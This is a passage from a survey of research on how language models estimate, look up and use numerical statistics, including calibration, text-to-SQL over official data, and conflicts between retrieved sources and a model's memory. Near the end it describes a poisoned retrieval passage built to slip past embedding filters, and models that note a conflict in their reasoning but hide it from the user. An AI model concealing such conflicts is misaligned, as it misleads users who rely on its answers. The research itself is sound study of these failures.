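In health, o4-mini's estimates were usually more accurate than estimates based on five patients, and sometimes more accurate than those based on 30. For jobs, estimates based on just five postings were usually more accurate than o4-mini's. The finance result probably reflects how uneven company funding is, since a few huge deals can make even an average of 30 companies unreliable.

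A model's estimate can still be useful alongside data. When the researchers updated o4-mini's distribution with 30 finance records, the result was more accurate than the records alone in 81.6% of cases. With 30 patients' records in health, it was more accurate in only 50.4% of cases, so the model added almost nothing.

Accuracy changed little when the researchers varied o4-mini's reasoning effort, GPT-4o's randomness, or the system prompt, which gives a model its general instructions. Asking for percentiles, or for a mean and standard deviation separately, also made little difference.

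The standard prompt may explain why reasoning made so little difference. Under that prompt, every model has to list relevant information about the quantity, propose at least three distributions and compare them before answering. GPT-4o was therefore already writing out steps, and the researchers did not test a prompt for the number alone. The experiment suggests that reasoning beyond those steps doesn't help, at least for models from 2024 and 2025.

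How the researchers asked for the distribution affected the models' confidence. Asking directly for its parameters worked best for o4-mini, and asking for percentiles worked best for GPT-4o. In both cases the better method produced wider distributions, which helped because the models were generally overconfident.

### Estimates read from internal states

A model may have more information about an obscure statistic than its written answer shows. As it processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They fitted a linear formula to estimate the statistic from the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state at the last token. They then tested the formula on counties in U.S. states that were not used to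 fit it.

The table compares these estimates with the model's written answers for US counties. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the estimates rank the counties in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation.

| Statistic | Written answer | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.41 | 0.71 |
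| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The model's written answers did well on common statistics, and it often recalled a county's population exactly. On less common statistics, its answers clustered on a few values, though its hidden states still separated the counties fairly well.

The comparison gives the hidden states an advantage because the formula is fitted to the true values for other counties, although a few dozen are usually enough. The formula may pick up what kind of place a county is and how that relates to overdue mortgages, in which case the model never held the statistic itself. But the researchers also trained a version on the model's own written answers instead of any true values for the statistic being estimated, and its correlations were still 7.2 percentage points higher on average than those of the written answers. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how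 far the estimates are from the true values.

Reasoning recovered only some of the information in a model's hidden states. Buckmann and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from. QwQ was much better on the three county statistics where Qwen did worst, but it was not consistently better overall. It used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen. Estimates from Qwen's hidden states were more accurate than both models' written answers on most statistics.

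QwQ put the national rate of overdue mortgages at around 3–4% in one passage of its reasoning and around 1.8% in another. It then adjusted the figure for local conditions in a New Jersey county. This is a sensible way to estimate an unknown rate, but the result can't be much more accurate than the national figure it starts from.

The hidden states also contain information about uncertainty. Piskorz and colleagues trained similar formulas to predict the median and percentiles of the numbers a model would write if sampled many times. This could make repeated sampling unnecessary, but a narrow spread does not mean the answers are accurate, because a model can give nearly the same wrong answer every time.

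### How often a stated range contains the truth

Someone who relies on a rough estimate also needs to know how far off it might be. If a model gives 90% ranges for many quantities, about 90% of those ranges should contain the true value, and the share that actually do is called the coverage.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki et al., 2025) measures coverage with FermiEval, a set of 1,000 Fermi problems from Science Olympiad, a school competition. It reserves half the problems for fitting corrections. The answer key gives each answer as a power of ten, and the model gives its range as two whole-number exponents.

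Across three small commercial models, ranges that should have contained the true value 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often the ranges contained the true value. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% of the time, and its 99% ranges 64% of the time.

Errors in the answer key may account for some of the misses. One problem asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10¹³. The state has an area of about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square meters and a penny covers about 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ square meters, so the answer is closer to 4 × 10¹⁴. A model that gave a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would be right but count as wrong. Still, such errors seem unlikely to explain a third of the answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked a different set, realFP, and flagged 5.5% of its answers as possibly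 wrong.

Epstein and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that reasoning itself makes a model overconfident because following one line of thought hides the alternatives. Later results give this little support. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models gave wider ranges for health statistics at higher reasoning effort, but the share of ranges containing the true value did not change significantly.

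In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future figures, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. This table shows, for three levels of reasoning effort, how often the ranges contained the true figure when the models had some background but no search tool.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
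| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | Not available | 65.0% |

Only the gain for Opus is clearly more than chance, and even with that gain, its coverage was more than 17 points short of 90%. Stating the target in the prompt had about as large an effect. With a search tool, GPT-5.4 covered 68.2% of the answers when the prompt named no confidence level and 75.3% when it asked for 90%. The best of the 11 models with search, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but most covered less than 65% of answers over 100,000.

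Recalibration narrowed the gap much more than reasoning did. Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction, which requires a set of questions with known answers. The method finds how far both ends of the model's ranges must move outward to include the desired share of those answers, then widens every new range by the same distance. This brought all three models' coverage close to the target. It also improved a score that penalizes both misses and unnecessary width; for the 99% ranges, the improvement was about 59%.

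A corrected range can still be too wide to be useful. If the correction had to move each end by three orders of magnitude, a range of one million to ten million would become one thousand to ten billion. The method also widens every range by the same factor, so it doesn't identify which estimates are bad.

For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each exponent as its next token. This method needs no questions with known answers, and it raised coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% for the three targets. The model's probabilities therefore reflected its uncertainty better than the ranges it wrote. However, users of most commercial models can't see enough of these probabilities to use the method.

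## Fetching the right figure from a database

Statistical offices have published many of the figures people ask for, so a system can look them up instead of relying on the model to recall or estimate them. But the system has to find the right figure among millions of similar ones. A search for a country's growth rate in 2024 can easily return its growth rate in 2023, or its inflation rate.

### From a question to a query

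To look up a figure, the system first turns the question into a query, an instruction that a database can run. The query has to specify the variable, the place and the date, along with any other conditions in the question. The system then runs the query, checks the unit of the result, and returns a value, or nothing if the database doesn't have the figure.

Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, give an example from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office. The question is how many students attended small Roman Catholic primary schools, on average, in 2003 and 2004. The office stores its figures under codes, so the system has to find the right table among more than 1,000 and then translate the question into these terms:

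| Part of the query | In the question | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Not stated | 03753eng |
| Variable | Number of students | EnrolledPupilsStudents_2 |
| School type | Primary | A025280 |
| Religious basis | Roman Catholic | A041917 |
| Size | Small | A041906 (fewer than 101 pupils) |
| Years | 2003 and 2004 | 2003SJ00 and 2004SJ00 |
| Calculation | On average | AVG |

The query returns 13,755. Using A041907 instead of A041906 would select schools with 101 to 201 pupils and return a number that looks just as plausible. A system with a 95% chance of getting each of the first six rows right would get all six right 74% of the time (0.95⁶), if the errors were independent.

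The question is also ambiguous. The figure of 13,755 is the total number of pupils in all such schools, averaged over the two years. The question could instead mean the average number of pupils per school, which would be no higher than 100.

Shorter questions leave even more to guess. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) takes a request for G7 growth and inflation indicators and lists 20 possible sources and 11 candidate indicators, including two versions of the US consumer price index. In another of its examples, an AI tool gave a debt figure of 117.1, but the publication it should have used had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The tool's answer would still just pass a 5% tolerance for the gross figure.

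Definitions can also differ between tables with similar labels. Lageweg and colleagues point out that one table may count biomass as green energy while another leaves it out, and that a municipality may merge with a larger one between years. Units cause similar problems, as they did in NutriBench, where the food records were per 100 g.

A figure can also be out of date. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that chatbots may drop the reference period or a note about revisions, and may keep quoting a series that the statistical office has replaced. Its evidence is indirect. It cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction.

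### Why similarity search suits topics better than numbers

Many retrieval systems search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the system returns the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. This works well for matching topics, such as "jobless rate" with a table on unemployment. But a report that sales grew by 2% and one that they grew by 20% are about the same topic, so their embeddings may be nearly the same.

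Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested this with 1,000 artificial finance questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For example, if the question is who owns over 15% of a company, one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other gives the investor 5%. A model passes if its embedding of the question is closer to the correct answer.

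The 13 embedding models tested were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and older types averaged 51%. Accuracy also depended on the format of the number, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.8 but only 50% for four-digit whole numbers.

This test is harder than many lookups because the model must judge whether one number is larger than another. A question about 2019 only requires finding a record with the same four digits, and Deng and colleagues left out questions about dates. Still, their results show that closely matching embeddings are very weak evidence that a number meets a condition.

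Fujimaki and Kato (2026), in *NumColBERT*, describe two causes. The embeddings of 2,000 and 20,000 may be almost the same, and even when they differ, the number has little influence on the total score. They worked with ColBERT, a search model that makes a separate embedding for each token and scores a document like this:

score = sum, over the tokens in the question, of the highest similarity to any token in the document

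Suppose a question has eight tokens, one of which is a number. A document with the same wording but the wrong number might score 0.9 for each of the seven other tokens and 0.5 for the number. A document with a correct number but different wording might score 0.8 for each of the seven and 0.9 for the number:

wrong number: 7 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 6.8

right number: 7 × 0.8 + 0.9 = 6.5

The document with the wrong number ranks first. Fujimaki and Kato trained their version to give more weight to numbers that express a condition. If the number counted four times as much, the scores would be 8.3 and 9.2, and the right document would rank first. They report that their version did substantially better on financial and medical searches than one given ordinary further training. But it is also meant to give less weight to numbers it treats as background, including dates. That could be a drawback for official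 statistics, where the date may be the only difference between two records.

Old and new versions of the same text pose a similar problem. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy. The paper cites a system that tracks versions and answered 90% of questions about changing documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

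Finding the right table is more like matching a topic, and embeddings help with it. Lageweg and colleagues compared a keyword search with a small ColBERT model trained on similar questions. The keyword search returned all the tables a question needed in its top five results for 33% of English questions, and ColBERT did so for 65%. For Dutch questions, the shares were 13% and 56%. The Dutch catalog has separate regional tables for different years whose descriptions are nearly identical, so even a good topic search can pick the wrong one.

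A sensible design therefore uses similarity search to find the variable and exact matching for the place and date.

### Google's Data Commons study

Data Commons, a Google project, follows part of this design. It combines more than 250 billion data points from sources such as the United Nations, census bureaus and health ministries. Its software finds the variable in a question by similarity search, finds the place by matching names, and uses fixed text patterns to detect requests such as rankings or comparisons. It then fits these parts into a template, such as "How many XX in YY", and runs the query.

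In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected language models to Data Commons in two ways. In the interleaved design, the model writes its answer and adds a short question for the database next to each statistic. The software then shows the database's figure beside the model's own so the reader can compare them. The researchers fine-tuned two Gemma models to write these questions, using about 400 answers that included them.

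The researchers tested the system on 101 questions they had written. Five of these, such as a request for a haiku, had nothing to do with statistics. An answer could contain several statistics, and this table covers only those for which the database returned a figure.

| | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Figures returned | 366 | 114 |
| Database's figure right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
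| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The database was right far more often than the models, but the models were a weak baseline. They were fairly small even for 2024, and the researchers observed that fine-tuning seemed to make them state more statistics. The 7B model may have filled its answers with guesses. The percentages in each column also leave about 7% of the figures unaccounted for.

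Most of the wrong figures from the database occurred when its question-answering software returned a related statistic instead of the one requested, often because the database lacked the right one. This happened for 26.5% of the figures with the smaller model and 21.1% with the larger. For another 7%, the model had generated an irrelevant question.

The paper gives conflicting rates for how often the database returned anything. The text says 23% to 24% of the models' questions, but the tables report 366 figures from 793 questions (46%) for the smaller model and 114 from 407 (28%) for the larger. If the tables are right, the database supplied a correct figure for about 27% of the smaller model's questions and 16% of the larger model's. The most common reason for a missing figure was that Data Commons did not have the data.

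In the other design, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model (9 or 27 billion parameters) reads the user's question and writes simpler questions for the database, such as what a statistic is in a given place. The software puts the resulting tables in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model that writes the answer. These prompts averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000, because a comparison can require data for every US state or every country over many years.

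| | With 9B question writer | With 27B question writer | Gemini 1.5 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with statistics | 24% | 29% | 9% |
| Statistics cited | 210 | 190 | 28 |
| Statistics judged accurate | 98.6% | 98.9% | 39% |

The 99% measures how accurately Gemini copied from the tables, because the evaluators checked its figures against the tables it had received. A figure from a table on the wrong topic could count as accurate. Both designs use the same software to find data, and in the interleaved design it returned the wrong statistic for more than a fifth of the figures. If it made errors as often in this design, the share of figures that correctly answered the user's question would be well below 99%.

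The comparison with Gemini alone is also weak. Gemini cited only 28 figures without the database, and about 11 were right. With the database, it cited seven to nine figures per answer, so a few good tables could account for many of the correct figures.

Gemini was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the figures, with only 72% to 76% of them accurate. Some conclusions were wrong, such as a list of the top five countries that left one of them out. Others went beyond the data, such as inferring from a median age of 35 that there were many young professionals and families.

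Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect the table design to become more useful as Data Commons grows. More data would help, but gaps in the database explained only 37.5% to 43.1% of the questions that got no statistical answer from it. In another 30.6% to 40.3%, the fine-tuned model had written incomplete or incorrect questions. Gemini also ignored the tables in some cases. When the researchers gave the question writer a full list of available variables, it became worse at choosing relevant ones, partly because a broad request such as "healthiest countries" matched too many variables.

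The database also has by far the most variables for the United States, fewer for other OECD countries, and fewer still for the rest of the world. Food tables have similar gaps, as Ma and colleagues found with Chinese dishes.

All of these results come from a small test that the researchers' own organization ran. The paper is also inconsistent about who checked the answers. It says in one place that the team writing the paper did most of the evaluations, and in another that the evaluators for the interleaved design were not authors or direct team members. Outside raters usually preferred answers with database figures to those from the models alone. However, the researchers suspect that raters like answers with statistics in general, so this preference is poor evidence that the figures were right.

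### ChatGPT and the IMF's growth rates

Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, tested whether ordinary chat assistants can deliver official figures. They asked for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, a publication of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The researchers work on an IMF initiative. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes their prompt and results.

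| Condition | Requests | ChatGPT's answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the *Outlook* loaded | 5 | 14% |

Ten requests can't produce a score of 34% if each table is marked right or wrong as a whole, so the percentages probably refer to individual growth rates. Each full table would have 56.

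The higher score in a single conversation does not mean that repeating a question improves the answer. Earlier tables stay in the model's input, where it can copy them, mistakes included, so the 10 tables amount to fewer than 10 independent attempts. The test with the publication loaded has the same problem, since one bad table at the start could have lowered the score for all five. That test is therefore weak evidence that loading the source makes answers worse, but its 14% score shows that loading the source was not enough to make the answers correct.

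In *Instilling Trust through Statistics*, the IMF's chief statistician, Kroese (2025), describes what appears to be the same test. Kroese writes that most of the figures were close but wrong, and argues that small errors may be worse than large ones because people are less likely to notice them. Whether they are worse depends on what the figure is for. A growth rate of 1.2% instead of 1.3% is an error in an official table, but it hardly matters in a rough comparison of countries. The IMF's percentages don't distinguish between small and large errors.

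If it was the same test, the results date from 2025 at the latest, and newer assistants that search the web or run code may do better. But searching does not guarantee the right figure. In 2025, a British group of market researchers asked several chatbots and search tools for the UK's gross domestic product in 1973. According to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, most gave a wrong answer or declined. One was right the first time, and another was right on the second attempt with the same prompt. The group's report attributes the errors mainly to searches that selected old web pages with outdated figures. A single question can't establish how often this happens, but such errors can arise because statistical offices revise their historical figures while the old pages remain online.

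### Having the model write the query

The IMF's remedy is StatGPT, a system in which the language model writes a query and does not generate the number. The system sends the query to a statistical agency's API, an interface through which programs request data, and the agency's database returns the published figure. Tebrake and colleagues state that users get the exact published figure "every time".

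That claim is reasonable about copying, since the model has no opportunity to change a digit. But if the query is wrong, the system will return an exact published figure for something else. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* gives the example of a system that matches "inflation" to whichever indicator is easiest to find. This approach also needs access to the right database. At the time of the British trial, StatGPT was not connected to the UK's official sources, even though some of them offered a suitable interface.

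Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure how often other systems with this design write the right query. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) gave 30 tasks to Claude Sonnet 5, using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The model had to write Python code that fetched the data and calculated the answer, such as the gap between female and male unemployment. Each prompt included the dataset's name, so the model did not have to search for it. Reasoning was turned off.

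An answer counted as correct only if the dataset, filters, format, values and unit were all right. Necula ran each task three times under four conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition:

| Condition | Correct | Ran but gave a wrong answer | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 25 | 46 | 19 |
| With a description of the dataset's codes and units | 46 | 23 | 21 |
| Description, plus up to two retries with error messages | 69 | 21 | 0 |
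| Description, plus up to two retries without error messages | 69 | 18 | 3 |

The description raised the share of runs with correct answers from 27.8% to 51.1%. It also reduced wrong filters from 39 to 4, so the main problem without the description was that the model did not know the right codes. Providing the description is also a form of retrieval, but the retrieved text describes the data and doesn't contain the answer.

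Retries raised the share of correct answers to 76.7%, whether or not the model saw an error message. The gain came almost entirely from programs that had failed to produce a usable answer. Without retries, there were 21 such failures, and in 15 of them Necula's safety checker had rejected the program for using a common Python module, so part of the gain is specific to this setup. Retries hardly changed the number of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer, because only an error triggered a retry. Even in the best condition, about one in five programs that ran gave a wrong answer with no sign of a problem.

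Many of the remaining errors were in the unit or format of the result. For example, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 6% is one percentage point but a 20% increase. In an earlier version of the test, the instructions did not specify how to write units or label rankings. The condition with error messages then scored only 53.3%, because the grading program rejected correct figures written in a different format.

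Lageweg and colleagues tested the harder task, in which the system also has to find the table. They used 308 English and 299 Dutch questions about subjects such as education, energy and crime. The prompt described the tables and codes, and the models wrote queries in SQL, a standard database language. This table shows how well the returned numbers matched the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

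| | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| English, correct tables supplied | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| English, five tables found by search | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Dutch, correct tables supplied | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Dutch, five tables found by search | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Having to search for the tables lowered every score by more than 0.2. The models could not have avoided part of this loss, because the search missed at least one necessary table for 35% of the English questions and 44% of the Dutch ones.

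Even with the correct tables, the models often chose the wrong codes. Depending on the model, 18% to 23% of the English queries and 27% to 35% of the Dutch ones lacked a needed filter, such as the right school size or sector. Most of these queries had a wrong code in its place. All four models chose wrong filters on the same 45 English questions and 79 Dutch ones, so asking a second model to confirm a query may not catch the mistake.

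The strictest score, which required the whole result to match, never exceeded 12%, but formatting accounted for much of the shortfall. When asked how much electricity the culture, sports and recreation sector in Amstelveen received in 2010, GPT-6 returned only the amount. The expected result also repeated the region, year and sector, so the answer counted as wrong. In each run with the correct tables, the queries for 17% to 53% of the questions selected the right data and returned the right values but still failed a more lenient version of this score.

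The questions may also differ from those people ask. The researchers generated queries at random, had GPT-4.1 suggest a question for each, and had experts from the statistical office correct the questions. The experts found that the English suggestions tended to spell out every detail, which probably makes them easier to match to codes than a vague request for "growth".

Every question in the Dutch benchmark has an answer, so it doesn't measure how often a system returns a number when it should return nothing. Lageweg and colleagues give the example of asking which Dutch cities have more inhabitants than Amsterdam. A correct query would return no cities, but a similarity search returns its closest match unless its designers set a minimum score. Necula recommends checking the dataset, codes, unit and calculation separately before the system answers, and having it decline when it can't make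 that check. The experiment did not include such a check, so it is unknown how many of the wrong answers the check would catch or how many correct ones it would block.

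## Using a retrieved figure correctly

A system that fetches a figure still relies on the model to use it properly. ChatGPT got only 14% of the growth rates in an IMF publication right, even with the publication loaded. The fetched figure can also be wrong, because the search returned the wrong record or the source contains an error. A model that would have answered correctly without the source should then ignore it.

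### Choosing between a source and a remembered answer

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how models make this choice. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from web pages. Most have numerical answers: 249 ask for drug doses, 238 for figures from news stories, 200 for years and 191 for Olympic records. Another 400 ask for names and places. (These counts add up to only 1,278.)

The researchers asked each question without a source and then with the page it came from. They left some pages unchanged and altered the answer in others. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten different factors, ranging from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. The standard prompt told the model to answer using the retrieved context. This table covers cases where either the model's own answer or the source was right, but not both.

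| Model | Took the source's answer when only its own was right | Took the source's answer when only the source was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

The first column shows context bias, which is how often a model adopted a wrong supplied answer when its own closed-book answer was right. Prior bias, the opposite mistake of keeping a wrong answer when the source is right, was much rarer, at 4% to 7%. The remaining answers matched neither the source nor the model's closed-book answer.

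Claude Opus followed wrong sources far less often than GPT-4o and used correct ones just as often, so its lower context bias did not come from ignoring sources in general. GPT-4 followed the source less often when prompted to use reasonable judgment than when prompted to adhere strictly to the source.

Even a model with a high context bias can gain from retrieval if the sources are mostly right. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a source and 94.1% with the unaltered page. With an altered page, it kept about a third of its right answers, which would make it right on roughly 15% of all questions. At these rates, retrieval improves accuracy as long as more than about 40% of the sources are right, which should be easy for a decent database.

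Models were more likely to prefer the source when they were less confident in their closed-book answer, a consistent but fairly weak relationship. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability that the model assigned to the answer's tokens. When this probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to prefer the source, depending on the subject and the model.

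### Why modest errors get through

The models resisted large distortions more than small ones. In one example, the question is the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation in adults. The correct answer in the source is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a source, and then gave these answers when the source contained different figures:

| Figure in the source | Change | GPT-4o's answer |
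|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | × 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | × 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | None | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | × 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | × 10 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o's own answer was wrong, so this isn't strictly context bias, but the example shows which errors are likely to cause harm. The model rejected 300 mg, which a misplaced decimal point would produce from 30 mg, but accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the maximum dose. It also rejected 12 mg, although 12 is closer than 45 to its own answer of 20, so distance from the remembered figure doesn't explain every choice.

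A model can still accept a large error. When asked about the Olympic record for 10,000 meters in speed skating, GPT-4o accepted a time ten times longer than the reference answer of 49.45 seconds. However, the reference answer is wrong, because it would require a speed of over 700 km/h, and the altered time of about eight minutes is closer to a possible one. Other questions about records may have similar faults.

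Apart from years, the smallest change in the test was 20%. Smaller errors probably go undetected even more often, and automatic filters may not catch them either. *RAGShield* (2026) describes a passage in which someone has changed the US standard tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The embeddings of the two versions have a similarity of 0.9997, where 1 is the maximum, so a filter that looks for unusual embeddings has almost nothing to detect. A majority vote among passages doesn't help if only one covers the deduction.

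Plausibility matters for other kinds of facts too. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions with a passage and told it to answer from its own knowledge. The model scored 89.2% when the passage matched that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contained an implausible false claim, and 33.7% when the false claim was plausible.

A model may be unable to recognize a bad figure unless it remembers a value to compare it with. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared models' trust in sources containing valid statistics with their trust in sources containing impossible ones. For all four models in the comparison, the trust scores differed by at most 0.03, whether reasoning was on or off. The models did respond to how rigorous the methodology sounded.

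### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

Wu and colleagues also tested a remedy based on confidence. The model answers the question twice, with and without the source, and the system returns the answer with the higher average token probability.

The raw probabilities are not directly comparable, because a model usually assigns a high probability to an answer it has just read. Suppose it answers 20 mg from memory with a probability of 0.82, and 45 mg from the source with a probability of 0.95. The simple method returns 45 mg because its probability is higher. The calibrated method compares each probability with others of the same kind. If 0.82 is higher than 70% of the model's probabilities for answers from memory, and 0.95 is higher than only 40% of its probabilities for answers from a source, the calibrated method returns 20 mg.

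This table shows the results for GPT-4o. The accuracy figures give equal weight to cases in which only the model was right and cases in which only the source was. (The published bias figures are half of those below, because they are shares of both kinds of case together.)

| Method | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.5% | 61% | 4% |
| Higher probability | 69.3% | 39% | 9% |
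| Higher percentile | 75.4% | 21% | 17% |

The calibrated method also raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 53.9% to 70.1% and Llama 3's from 50.0% to 64.9%. Returning closed-book answers at random, often enough to produce the same prior bias, gave 57.5% accuracy, so the probabilities carry information about which answer is right.

Whether the remedy helps in practice depends on how often the source is right. Let *f* be the share of these conflicts in which the source is right and the model is wrong. The percentage of conflicts in which GPT-4o chooses the wrong answer is then:

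no correction: 61 × (1 − *f*) + 4 × *f*

higher percentile: 21 × (1 − *f*) + 17 × *f*

GPT-4o's error rates with and without the correction are equal when the source is right in about 75% of conflicts. If the source is right in 95% of conflicts, GPT-4o chooses wrongly in about 7% of them without the correction and about 17% with it. The correction would therefore make a system with a reliable database less accurate. It also requires access to token probabilities.

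In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) prove that under any fixed rule for settling conflicts, the expected score changes linearly with the share of sources that are right, so the best rule for one database can be poor for another. They propose giving the system an estimate of how often its source is right, along with separate evidence of what the model knows.

In one study, language models wrote notes about the relevant facts before answering. On questions that the model could answer alone but for which the source was wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered only 8.2% correctly with ordinary prompting and 67.0% with the notes. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 12.0% to 32.2%. The questions were about facts in Wikidata, a public database, and were not specifically numerical.

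### Newer models and reasoning

Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024. In more recent tests, models still adopt false information, but few of these tests focus on numbers.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as who directed a film. GPT-5.5 repeated the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1% of the time. When the models had first stated their own answers, the rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1%. These rates overstate the problem, because many of the questions were obscure and a model could take a bare statement in the prompt as something the user wants it to assume. When instructed to use their own knowledge, five models followed the false sentence in 6% to 71% of cases.

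*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used a fairer prompt, which warned that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed. On 1,827 questions about events from 2020 to 2024, o4-mini gave the planted false answer 33.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 42.7%, and three other models about 80%. These rates include questions that the models could not answer alone. Only 2.3% of the false passages came from changing a number.

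A prompt that asked the models to check the passage, but also to use it as the main basis for their answer, raised adoption of the false answer to 87.0% for o4-mini and 74.8% for GPT-5.1. It also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. A different prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the models to give priority to their own knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 right answers it had lost to false passages under the checking prompt, and its accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point.

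Such a prompt can only protect answers the model already has. GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers about events after its training data ended, even with the fairer prompt. The same problem often arises with current economic figures, which people look up because the model can't have learned them.

These results don't show that reasoning models handle conflicts better. Lai and Huang ran OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, at high effort, and it was the most resistant of the five models to false passages under one prompt but among the least resistant under another. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it tested the same models with reasoning on and off. Without added information, reasoning raised accuracy by 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for a Hunyuan model. With misleading information, the gain for Qwen shrank to 2 or 3 points. With two misleading items,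 Hunyuan did worse with reasoning than without it.

A model may also mention a conflict in its reasoning but not tell the user about it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, by adding a false claim to multiple-choice questions that all five could reliably answer without it. About a third of the responses flagged the false claim, and those responses were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict noticeably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. A user who sees only the final answer would then have no reason to check the figure.

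### Financial reports with and without the right document

Financial reports are a useful test because they mix text with tables and contain many similar figures. *T²-RAGBench* (Strich, Isgorur and colleagues, 2025) contains 23,088 questions with numerical answers, drawn from 7,318 financial documents. The paper compares how models perform with no document, with documents found by a search, and with the correct document (oracle context). This table shows the share of correct answers for Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

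| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Three documents from the best search | 40.9% | 41.0% |
| Correct document supplied | 72.7% | 73.7% |

The best search combined keywords with embeddings, but the correct document was among its top three results for only 49.4% of questions. If Llama had answered 72.7% of the questions in that group correctly and none of the others, it would have scored 35.9%. It scored 40.9%, so search failures are enough to explain the gap between the last two rows. The extra right answers may come from reports for other years, which often repeat the same figures. It's also possible that questions with easily found documents are easier to answer.

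More than a quarter of the answers were wrong even with the correct document. QwQ's reasoning made little difference overall, but Llama also wrote short steps and a formula, so comparing the two models doesn't show how reasoning differs from answering directly.

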